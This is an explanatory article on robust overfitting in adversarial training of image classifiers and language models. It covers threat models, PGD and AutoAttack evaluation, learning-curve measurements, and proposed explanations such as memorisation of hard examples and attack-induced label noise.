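# Overfitting in adversarial training: robust overfitting and multi-peaked detector scores

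## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an attack program alters the examples so that the model gets them wrong, and the model then learns from the altered versions. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, though Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found applications in malware detection and robotics in their survey, *Adversarial Training*.

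A model overfits when it fits the particulars of its training so closely that it does worse on new inputs. Like any model, an adversarially trained model can overfit to its training images. It can also overfit to the attack program used in its training. Telling these failures apart requires care about what "robust" means and how it is measured.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), altering each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record changed an image classifier's answer, though the alteration was invisible to the eye.

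Robustness to such inputs means little unless we specify what the attacker may do, because an attacker who can replace the whole picture will always win. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask every defence to specify a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, no experiment could properly contradict the claim that a model is robust.

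Image researchers usually define the attacker's capabilities by a set of allowed changes, Δ, and a perturbation budget, ε. Under an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") budget, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. The common setting is 8 units on the 0–255 pixel scale, written as 8/255. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, separates white-box attackers, who know the system fully, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about it and may only be able to send queries. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, since designs rarely stay secret.

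Researchers use these budgets for convenience. Someone trying to get malware past a scanner does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend testing with small changes because a model that fails such a test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, even though passing does not imply safety against them.

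### The objective and one round of training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, give the version for a finite training set:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is its correct label, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents an attacker choosing the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents the trainer choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the loss stayed small for every allowed δ, no allowed attack could succeed on those training examples.

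Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry and colleagues used PGD on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2. One round goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of images and give each a random starting change δ within the budget.
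2. Compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. Move every pixel by 2 units in whichever direction raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters in this step, and its size plays no part.
3. Project back into the allowed set. Under an ℓ∞ budget this is plain clipping: if a pixel's total change has reached 9, set it to 8. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255.
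4. After seven repetitions of steps 2 and 3, freeze the altered images, compute the loss on them, and update the weights by ordinary gradient descent.

The attack on the next batch uses the updated weights, so the adversarial examples change as the model does. Step 4 treats δ as fixed, even though δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial training loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

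Seven attack steps plus one weight update take about eight passes through the network, where ordinary training takes one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, needs much less computation because it takes a single step of full size, δ = ε · sign(gradient). They trained a network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images of handwritten digits, which cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks that they trained on digits with random noise of the same size still got 86% to 90% of the FGSM examples wrong.

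### A linear example

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, weights w = (2, −1) and no constant term. It answers +1 when the weighted sum w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. For the input x = (1, 1), whose correct label is +1, the margin is the label times the weighted sum, or 2 − 1 = 1. A positive margin means the classifier's answer is correct.

Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the attacker's best option is to move each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the first coordinate and raises the second. The margin drops by 2ε + ε = 3ε, or in general by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. At ε = 0.2, the input becomes (0.8, 1.2) and the margin is 0.4, so the prediction is still correct. The margin reaches zero at ε = 1/3. At ε = 0.4, the input becomes (0.6, 1.4), the margin is −0.2, and the prediction flips. FGSM finds this worst case exactly in one step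 because the gradient of a linear model points the same way everywhere, so more steps would not improve the attack.

With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), and a learning rate of 1, one training update on the attacked input (0.6, 1.4) moves the weights to about (2.33, −0.23). The update shrinks the second weight, which the attacker was exploiting, so the sum of absolute weights falls from 3 to 2.56. The worst-case margin at ε = 0.4 rises from −0.2 to 1.08. An ordinary update on the clean input gives weights of about (2.27, −0.73). Their absolute values still sum to 3, so the attack still lowers the margin by 1.2, and the worst-case margin rises to only 0.34.

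With only two inputs, the attack looks crude because 0.4 is a large share of 1. But the damage grows with the number of inputs, even if the change to each one stays the same size. In a linear model with 3,000 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.01, a budget of 8/255 can reduce the margin by 0.94. Goodfellow and colleagues offered this explanation for why invisible changes work.

### Clean error, robust error and the strength of the attack

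Clean error is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets wrong. Robust error is the share it gets wrong under attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right. Strictly, an input should count as robust only if the model answers correctly for every allowed change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench* (2020) that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

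Researchers report a model's error under a particular attack. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the model fails on that input, but if it finds none, the search may just have been poor. In the two-input example at ε = 0.4, a weak attack that changed only the second coordinate would leave a margin of 0.6, and the input would be counted as robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Certification methods prove a lower bound, though often a very loose one.

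The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With the same weights and a fixed perturbation budget, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

More steps don't guarantee a good search either. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated results to the use of PGD with a fixed step size and the standard cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its answers. This is an example of gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the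 gradient no longer leads to them. In the worst case they tested, a model scored 89.48% under one strong gradient attack and 0.00% under another.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. This is PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a loss that rescaling the outputs cannot affect, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
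- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 deterministic models from published defences, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. The Mądry group's model fell only modestly, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, but several other defences lost nearly all their reported robustness.

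AutoAttack is a minimum test of robustness, as Croce and Hein acknowledge. A new defence may happen to disable all four of its attacks, so Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built around AutoAttack, addresses this partly by excluding models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, since standard attacks handle these poorly. It also flags results that look unreliable and invites outsiders to attack those models.

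An attack's measured strength depends even on the software library that implements it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored each attack by how close it came, over a range of budgets, to the best result from all the attacks tested. The same Auto-PGD attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A robust accuracy figure is close to uninterpretable unless the report also gives the attack, its implementation and its budget.

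*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models at ℓ∞ 8/255. They averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the most robust model reached 93.6% and 75.28%. On average, the models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a similar architecture.

### Three things a model can overfit to

In the training objective, the sum over i stands in for all the inputs the model will ever meet, the attack program for the true maximum, and the set Δ for whatever real attackers will do. A model can overfit to any of these three, and each kind of overfitting needs its own test.

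| The model overfits to | Keep fixed in the test | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|
| The training examples | Attack and budget | Use new inputs of the same kind |
| The attack procedure | Inputs and budget | Use a stronger or different attack |
| The threat model or budget | Inputs | Allow larger changes or another kind of change |

Rice and colleagues coined the term "robust overfitting" for overfitting to the training examples, where robust error on test images rises late in training while robust loss on the training images keeps falling. A network can also overfit to the attack procedure. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle FGSM but had no resistance to PGD under the same budget. An exact inner maximum would prevent overfitting to the attack on the training examples, but robust overfitting could still occur.

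Failure outside the threat model is the most contested of the three, because it is arguably not a failure. Training a model against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 does not guarantee robustness to rotations, and Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside the stated threat model does not break the defence, though it is useful to know about. The distinction matters less to someone who has to rely on the model. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that training against one type of change can leave a model more vulnerable to others, and proved that some trade-off is unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports the same kind of harm on photographs after training against elastic deformations.

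Widening Δ helps, but it involves a tradeoff. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes together. At each attack step, they chose whichever kind of change increased the loss most. The network kept 47.0% accuracy when the attacker could pick any of the three, compared with 40.6% for simpler ways of combining the attacks. This threat model is broader, but it still doesn't cover changes outside the three sets used in training.

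### Detectors and their scores

A detector gives each input a score, and the system flags the input as an attack if the score exceeds a threshold. Adversarial training applies directly to detectors, with the attacker looking for allowed changes that push an attack's score below the threshold and the detector training on the results. The attacker usually wants only this kind of error. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where making a harmless program look malicious may be of no use.

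At a given threshold, a detector's false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags, and its recall is the share of attacked inputs it flags. Suppose four benign inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four attacked inputs score 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 gives a false-positive rate of 25% and a recall of 75%. In this example, lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall to 100% and leaves the false-positive rate at 25%.

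AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random attacked input scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. In the example, the attacked input scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairings, so the AUROC is 0.94. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Like robust error, recall and AUROC depend on which attack produced the attacked inputs, and a weak attack inflates both.

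Detectors with the same AUROC can also perform differently at the low false-positive rates that matter in use. A detector that ranks 90% of attacked inputs above every benign input and the other 10% below every benign input has an AUROC of 0.90 and can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms. A detector that ranks 10% of benign inputs above every attacked input and the other 90% below every attacked input also has an AUROC of 0.90, but it catches no attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

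## Robust overfitting: how test robustness falls as training continues

In adversarial training, robustness on test images can fall as training continues, which is called robust overfitting. The last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) can therefore be much less robust than an earlier one. When an ordinary image classifier is trained, error on new images usually keeps falling or levels off, even after the network fits all its training images, so the last checkpoint is normally about as good as any.

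### How far robustness falls

Rice and colleagues published the first systematic measurements of robust overfitting, using SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). On all but ImageNet, they trained each network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images, against a ten-step PGD attack. The best robust error in the table is the lowest that any checkpoint reached on the test images, and the final robust error is the average over the last five epochs. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are standard convolutional networks with 18 and 50 layers, and a Wide ResNet has more channels in each layer.

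| Dataset | Budget | Network | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | ResNet-18 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Wide ResNet | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | ResNet-18 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
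| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | ResNet-18 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, size unclear | ResNet-50 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

Robust test error rose in every run. In the CIFAR-10 run with the ℓ∞ budget, clean error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so someone who watched only clean accuracy would have thought the model was still improving. Robust error on the training images also keeps falling, so the decline in robustness is visible only when someone attacks images that the network has not trained on.

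The ImageNet results, which look far worse than the rest, come from a different kind of experiment. Rice and colleagues took two robust networks that another group had released and continued training them at a low learning rate. The ℓ∞ network started with a robust error of 66.4% and improved to 62.7% at its best checkpoint. Over the last five epochs, its robust error averaged 85.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points, compared with 0.41 points for CIFAR-10. Because the error varied this much, its lowest value is partly luck, and the 22.8-point rise is a mixture of decline and noise. Measured from the starting error, the rise is still about 19 points, so most of it is probably real. The standard deviation describes differences between epochs of a single run, and a second run might have ended with a different error.

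The version of the paper published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures as the preprint. Both versions give the ℓ2 budget on ImageNet as 76/255 in the results table but 128/255 in the text. The preprint's appendix gives a third value, a radius of 3, with attack steps of size 0.5. The third value is probably right, because only it leaves room for several steps of that size.

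Rice and colleagues measured robustness with much the same PGD attack that they used in training, so their results don't show whether the networks became less robust in general or only against PGD. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 with PGD on CIFAR-10 and tested it with other kinds of attack. Its robust accuracy still fell between the best and last checkpoints, which PGD-specific weaknesses can't explain. It fell from 47.35% to 41.42% under AutoAttack, from 53.47% to 48.90% under the gradient-free Square Attack, and from 55.76% to 51.63% under RayS, which uses only the network's predicted label.

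The drop in robust accuracy varies with the network and the data. Under AutoAttack, Dong and colleagues measured a drop of 3.1 points for VGG-19, an older convolutional design, and 6.3 points for a large Wide ResNet. A ResNet-18 lost 8.1 points on SVHN and 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet, where its best robust accuracy was only 17.2%.

### The learning curve

In the CIFAR-10 runs of Rice and colleagues, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and drops to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 150. Robust test error falls sharply to its minimum just after the first learning-rate drop. Then it starts to rise, and most of the increase happens soon afterwards, well before the end of training.

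The SVHN runs suggest that the learning-rate drop itself isn't the cause, despite this timing. They started at a learning rate of 0.01, and robust test error began to rise before any drop. In the ℓ2 run, it was already rising after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues infer that overfitting sets in once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it. The ℓ2 network on ImageNet fits this account, since its performance barely changed until they lowered its learning rate to 0.001.

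A gentler schedule might seem like an easy way out. Rice and colleagues tried four on a ResNet-18:

- many small reductions spread over 500 epochs
- a linear decline between epochs 100 and 150
- a cosine curve that falls from 0.1 to 0
- a cyclic schedule that climbs to 0.2 and then falls back to 0

The error curves became smoother, but the networks still overfitted, and none matched the abrupt schedule's lowest robust error. Unusually, the cyclic schedule's best checkpoint came near the end of training. When Rice and colleagues extended that schedule to 300 epochs, both its best and final error got worse.

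Tuning the abrupt learning-rate schedule helped little, and every tuned run still overfitted. The ResNet-18's best robust error was 46.7% with the standard settings, 46.0% with a learning rate of 0.006 after the drop, and 49.3% with a rate of 0.05.

A short training run can avoid the decline by ending before it starts. With single-step FGSM training, robust error in a 200-epoch run fell to 53.7% at its best but rose to 59.8% by the end. A 50-epoch run with the cyclic schedule finished at 53.2%. But Rice and colleagues had to choose the number of epochs carefully, because a shorter run left the network undertrained and a longer one led to overfitting again.

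### Model size and double descent

Training a network for longer or making it larger lets it fit more complicated patterns. In ordinary deep learning, this extra complexity often leads to double descent, in which test error falls, rises as the model becomes able to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again. If robust overfitting were the rising part of this curve, a large enough network might reach the second fall.

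Rice and colleagues tested this by training 28-layer Wide ResNets of different widths. They did find double descent across model sizes, with robust test error falling steadily once the width factor (a multiplier on the number of channels) exceeded 5. But robust error still rose during training at every width. With a width factor of 10, it was 43.2% at the best checkpoint and 51.4% at the end. With a width factor of 20, the largest they tested, it was 41.8% and 48.8%. The wider network was therefore still worse at the end of training than the narrower one at its best.

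Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena. Dong and colleagues later qualified this conclusion by training for much longer, with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights). In a Wide ResNet with a width factor of 5, robust test error rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network, it only rose, while a small network improved steadily. Dong and colleagues describe robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent over training time.

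This makes little practical difference for training runs of normal length. Dong and colleagues also tried the usual abrupt learning-rate drops, and the second descent did not appear within 1,000 epochs, perhaps because the learning rate was too small by then. But their constant-rate experiment complicates the idea of a learning-rate threshold, because a network can overfit at 0.1 if training lasts long enough. Lower rates may just make test robustness fall sooner.

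### TRADES and comparisons between methods

Robust overfitting affected comparisons between training methods before researchers recognised it. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a network to classify clean images correctly and adds a penalty when its predictions change under attack. The weight on the penalty sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Its reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 looked like a substantial improvement over ordinary PGD training.

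That result depended on an early checkpoint. The public TRADES code stopped training after 76 epochs, one epoch after its first learning-rate drop and therefore close to the point where robust error is lowest. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for the full length of the longer schedule, its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end.

They then used the best checkpoint for ordinary PGD training too. With the same Wide ResNet architecture and the same 20-step test attack, PGD training reached a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the published TRADES result. Their own version of the attack was a little stronger and gave robust errors of 45.0% for TRADES and 43.2% for PGD training. The 43.2% is the CIFAR-10 figure in the table above.

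Most of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from when training stopped. Rice and colleagues argue that early stopping can match almost all the recent gains over PGD training, though TRADES is the rival method they reran to show this. Later results from Dong and colleagues are more favorable to TRADES. In their AutoAttack tests on a ResNet-18, its best robust accuracy was 48.50%, compared with 47.35% for PGD training. TRADES also reduced robust overfitting but didn't prevent it, losing 3.0 points by the last checkpoint, about half as much as PGD training lost.

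### Choosing the best checkpoint on test data

The best robust errors in the table are slightly too low, because Rice and colleagues picked each checkpoint by its error on the test images and then reported that same error. The lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be lower than the true value.

Suppose 50 checkpoints all have a true robust error of 47%. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, chance alone gives each measured error a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If the measurements were independent, the lowest of the 50 would be about 1.1 points below the true error on average. Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, so the actual gap should be smaller.

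To measure the effect of choosing a checkpoint on test data, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set. The checkpoint they chose using these images had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error. In this case, choosing on test data accounted for only 0.2 points, far too little to explain the decline. Error measured on 1,000 validation images has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points by the same calculation, which is small enough to detect a decline as large as the one in the ℓ∞ run on CIFAR-10.

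Noise also affects the gap between best and final error. A run whose error fluctuates without getting worse will still show a gap, because its lowest error is below its average. Rice and colleagues found a gap of 6.9 points in a run with extra unlabelled images, even though the smoothed error curve was fairly flat, and they attributed most of that gap to fluctuation. To tell overfitting from fluctuation, we need the whole learning curve as well as the best and final errors.

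Reporting both checkpoints, and choosing the best one on separate validation images, avoids most of these problems. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) does this in its CIFAR-10 comparisons.

### Transformers and language models

The measurements so far come from convolutional networks. There is less evidence about robust overfitting in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use an attention mechanism, as language models do, to relate the patches to each other.

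*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) tested 80 epochs of adversarial training, instead of the default 40, on two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. The longer training made neither model more robust and may have reduced their final robustness. By comparison, ordinary training of a Swin network on ImageNet typically runs for 300 epochs. The lack of improvement is consistent with robust overfitting, but it is weaker evidence than a measured drop of several points.

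More recent work on transformers and large pre-trained models addresses somewhat different questions. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyzes theoretically when overfitting is harmless in a simplified transformer, which depends partly on the perturbation budget. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and adversarially trains only a small set of prompt vectors. It uses "robust generalization overfitting" to mean that robustness fails to carry over from the training classes to new ones, which could happen even if robustness never fell during training.

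*Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu and Rao, 2023) gives more direct evidence for language models. Zhu and Rao adversarially trained BERT-base, a language model already trained on a large body of text, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the training methods they used alter the numerical vectors that represent the words. They compared three such methods, FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, each with ten attack steps.

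With all three methods, robust loss on the training sentences fell to near zero within a few epochs. On the test sentences it kept rising from the early epochs over 100 epochs of training, without the brief improvement that image classifiers show after a learning-rate drop. When Zhu and Rao attacked the training sentences again from new random starting points, the FreeLB and TAVAT models still resisted nearly all the attacks. Zhu and Rao report similar results with other datasets and model architectures.

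These results mainly concern loss, which can rise without any increase in error. If an attacked sentence is positive and the model lowers its probability of "positive" from 0.4 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.92 to 2.30, but the model is wrong both times. The rising test loss shows that the models became worse at assigning probabilities under attack. We can't infer from it how many more sentences they got wrong, so we can't directly compare the size of the effect with the image results.

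### Which test images lose their robustness

Average robustness could fall because a few images change or because many change in both directions. Lee and Chung (2026) examined this image by image in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds and compared the best and last checkpoints under a 20-step PGD attack. Their "Forgotten Set" consists of the test images that the best checkpoint classifies correctly under attack but the last checkpoint misclassifies.

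| Result under attack | PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at both checkpoints | 34.36% | 40.24% |
| Correct only at the best checkpoint (Forgotten Set) | 10.21% | 7.32% |
| Correct only at the last checkpoint | 3.30% | 3.72% |
| Wrong at both checkpoints | 52.13% | 48.72% |

With PGD training, robust accuracy therefore fell from 44.6% to 37.7%, a net loss of 6.9 points. More images changed than this net loss suggests. Almost a quarter of the images that the network classified correctly under attack at its best checkpoint were in the Forgotten Set. With TRADES, the net loss was 3.6 points, again about half that of PGD training.

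Some of these changes would happen without overfitting, because images close to a decision boundary can switch sides between any two checkpoints. The 3.30% of images that became robust gives a rough idea of how common such switches are. The Forgotten Set was about three times as large with PGD training and twice as large with TRADES, so random switching can't explain most of the loss from PGD training.

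Lee and Chung also tested the last checkpoint on the Forgotten Set with smaller perturbation budgets. With no attack, it classified more than 95% of these images correctly. Its accuracy dropped steeply as the budget grew and was close to zero at 8/255, which follows from how they defined the set. The network still classifies almost all the "forgotten" images correctly when they are unperturbed, but a smaller change than before is now enough to make it misclassify them.

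*Forget Me Not* (2025) found that ordinarily trained networks also come to misclassify some unperturbed test images they once classified correctly, even on standard datasets where overall test accuracy shows no overfitting. The effect was weaker there, and newly learned images made up for the ones lost. In Lee and Chung's PGD-trained networks, by contrast, about three images lost robustness for every one that gained it.

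## Why adversarially trained models memorise

Researchers have proposed at least six explanations for robust overfitting. Most involve memorisation. A large network can learn the correct label for each training image and its altered versions without learning much that carries over to other images. The explanations differ on which images cause the overfitting and what the network loses by fitting them. Most experiments use CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

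### Hard examples and one-hot labels

Ordinary networks can memorise images with randomly assigned labels. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks can also do this under attack, where they must give the same arbitrary answer for every allowed change to an image. (This is Yinpeng Dong, not Chengyu Dong, who led the work on label noise and double descent.) With TRADES, a Wide ResNet reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images with random labels, so it has enough capacity to memorise them. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout did little to prevent this. PGD training failed to converge on the same task, so memorisation also depends on the training method.

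Most real training labels are correct, but they are one-hot, giving one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues argue that this format leads adversarially trained models to memorise. Some photographs lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack pushes them closer. The prediction for such an image should be uncertain, but training on a one-hot label penalises any uncertainty. Late in training, the network can avoid this penalty by memorising the image.

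Robust overfitting does not occur at small perturbation budgets, where one-hot labels are more appropriate. Two networks trained from different random seeds also ranked the training images by adversarial loss in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so hardness seems to depend largely on the image and not on the training run. Both findings fit the explanation that memorising hard images causes robust overfitting, but neither shows that it does.

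Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, tested this more directly. They scored each training image by its "learning stability", the share of epochs in which the network classified it correctly under attack. They then removed the lowest-scoring images and retrained from scratch.

Removing about 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images eliminated robust overfitting in PGD training, while TRADES required removing about 50%. Removing the same number of images at random usually left the overfitting in place, so the size of the training set can't explain the result. Discarding up to 40% of the images, lowest scores first, reduced robust accuracy at the best checkpoint by less than one point. Hard images are useful in ordinary training, where the less stable half of CIFAR-10 gave higher clean accuracy than the more stable half.

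This is good evidence that the hard images matter, but it doesn't explain how learning them harms robustness on other images. Chengyu Dong's group conjecture that the network forgets robust features to fit the hard images. Many of the lowest-scoring images they examined were ambiguous, but they concluded that wrong labels were not the whole problem.

Yinpeng Dong's group kept the hard images but softened what the network learns from them. Their method, temporal ensembling, stores a running average of the network's predictions for each training image. After each epoch, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the current prediction. The training loss then includes a penalty on the squared distance between this average and the prediction for the attacked image, with a weight that rises to 30.

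Suppose the average for an image is 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog". Raising the "cat" prediction from 0.7 to nearly 1 would lower the ordinary loss by about 0.36, but at full weight the penalty would rise by 30 × (0.3² + 0.3²) = 5.4. The total loss would therefore increase, so training discourages near-certain predictions.

Under ten-step PGD, temporal ensembling reduced the drop in robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints of a ResNet-18 from 7.72 points to 0.96. It also raised the best robust accuracy from 52.64% to 55.79%, but lowered clean accuracy by one to two points. Label smoothing, which moves the same small amount of probability to the other classes for every image, still left a drop of 4.80 points. The smaller drop with temporal ensembling supports the view that some images need softer labels than others.

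### Label noise that the attack creates

Chengyu Dong and colleagues give a closely related explanation, but they attribute the problem to label noise in the data. An attack can make an image more ambiguous, which changes its true label distribution (the probability that each class is correct). Adversarial training still gives the attacked image the clean image's label.

Suppose that after an attack, the correct label for a certain kind of cat image is "cat" only 80% of the time and "dog" the other 20%. If the training set still labels all these images "cat", about 20% of those labels are noise, even though every label was right before the attack. On new images of this kind, a model that predicts "cat" with probability 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50. If it memorises the training labels and predicts "cat" with probability 0.99, its average loss rises to 0.93.

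Chengyu Dong's group prove a lower bound on the share of noisy labels:

label noise ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σₘ/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − sampling error

Here q is the average probability that the clean label is correct, L limits how quickly the true class probability changes with the image, and σₘ and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability. The proof assumes error-free labelling of the clean images, smooth class probabilities and a one-step attack on a classifier whose outputs equal those probabilities. A second version allows a realistic, adversarially trained classifier but adds error terms. When the perturbation budget ε is small, the bound rises with ε and falls as the data become less ambiguous. The constants are unknown for photographs, so the bound gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

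In their main experiment, the attack did not change during training. They altered each of 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, using an adversarially trained classifier, and trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. The network overfitted prominently with changes of up to 16/255, but did not overfit when trained on the unaltered images.

A control experiment replaced the adversarial changes with Gaussian noise, which is random and should not change the true labels. It used noise as large as 80/255 so that test error was comparable to that in the adversarial case. The network still did not overfit, so making the images harder to classify isn't enough to cause overfitting.

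The Gaussian noise control doesn't fully isolate the effect of label noise. Unlike Gaussian noise, adversarial changes point towards particular wrong classes, and a network might overfit to that structure even if the true labels stayed the same. Measuring the label noise directly would require people to label the attacked images.

The remedy replaces the copied labels. Chengyu Dong's group first adversarially train one network, then use its predictions on attacked images as part of the labels for a second network:

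new label = λ × (softened prediction of the first network) + (1 − λ) × (one-hot label)

A temperature T controls the softening, and T and λ are chosen to minimise loss on attacked validation images. On CIFAR-10, the chosen values were T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. The drop under AutoAttack fell from 5.93 points to 0.25, compared with 2.43 points for the fixed values T = 2 and λ = 0.5 from earlier work. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 5.04 points to 0.12. These results fit the label-noise account, which predicts that calibrated labels work better than arbitrary soft ones, but they don't rule out other reasons why soft labels might help.

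### Training examples that become too easy

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which examples cause robust overfitting. They trained networks with budgets from 0 to 10/255 and compared the losses on the attacked training images. At small budgets, where robust overfitting did not occur, most images had a small loss. At large budgets, some images had a small loss and others a large one.

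Yu and colleagues then fixed the perturbation budget at 8/255 and removed examples according to their loss. Removing small-loss examples throughout training prevented robust overfitting, but removing large-loss examples at about epoch 100, just before it usually starts, did not. Most of the harm came from examples whose loss became small only after the learning-rate drop at epoch 100. They suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on these images becomes too weak for the network to learn anything useful from them.

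The result of this experiment is just as consistent with the idea that fitting any image too closely is harmful, whether it was easy or hard to begin with. The algorithm removes an example by giving it no weight while its loss is in the chosen range. An image that the network has fitted well therefore stops contributing to training until its loss rises again, which amounts to early stopping for each image separately.

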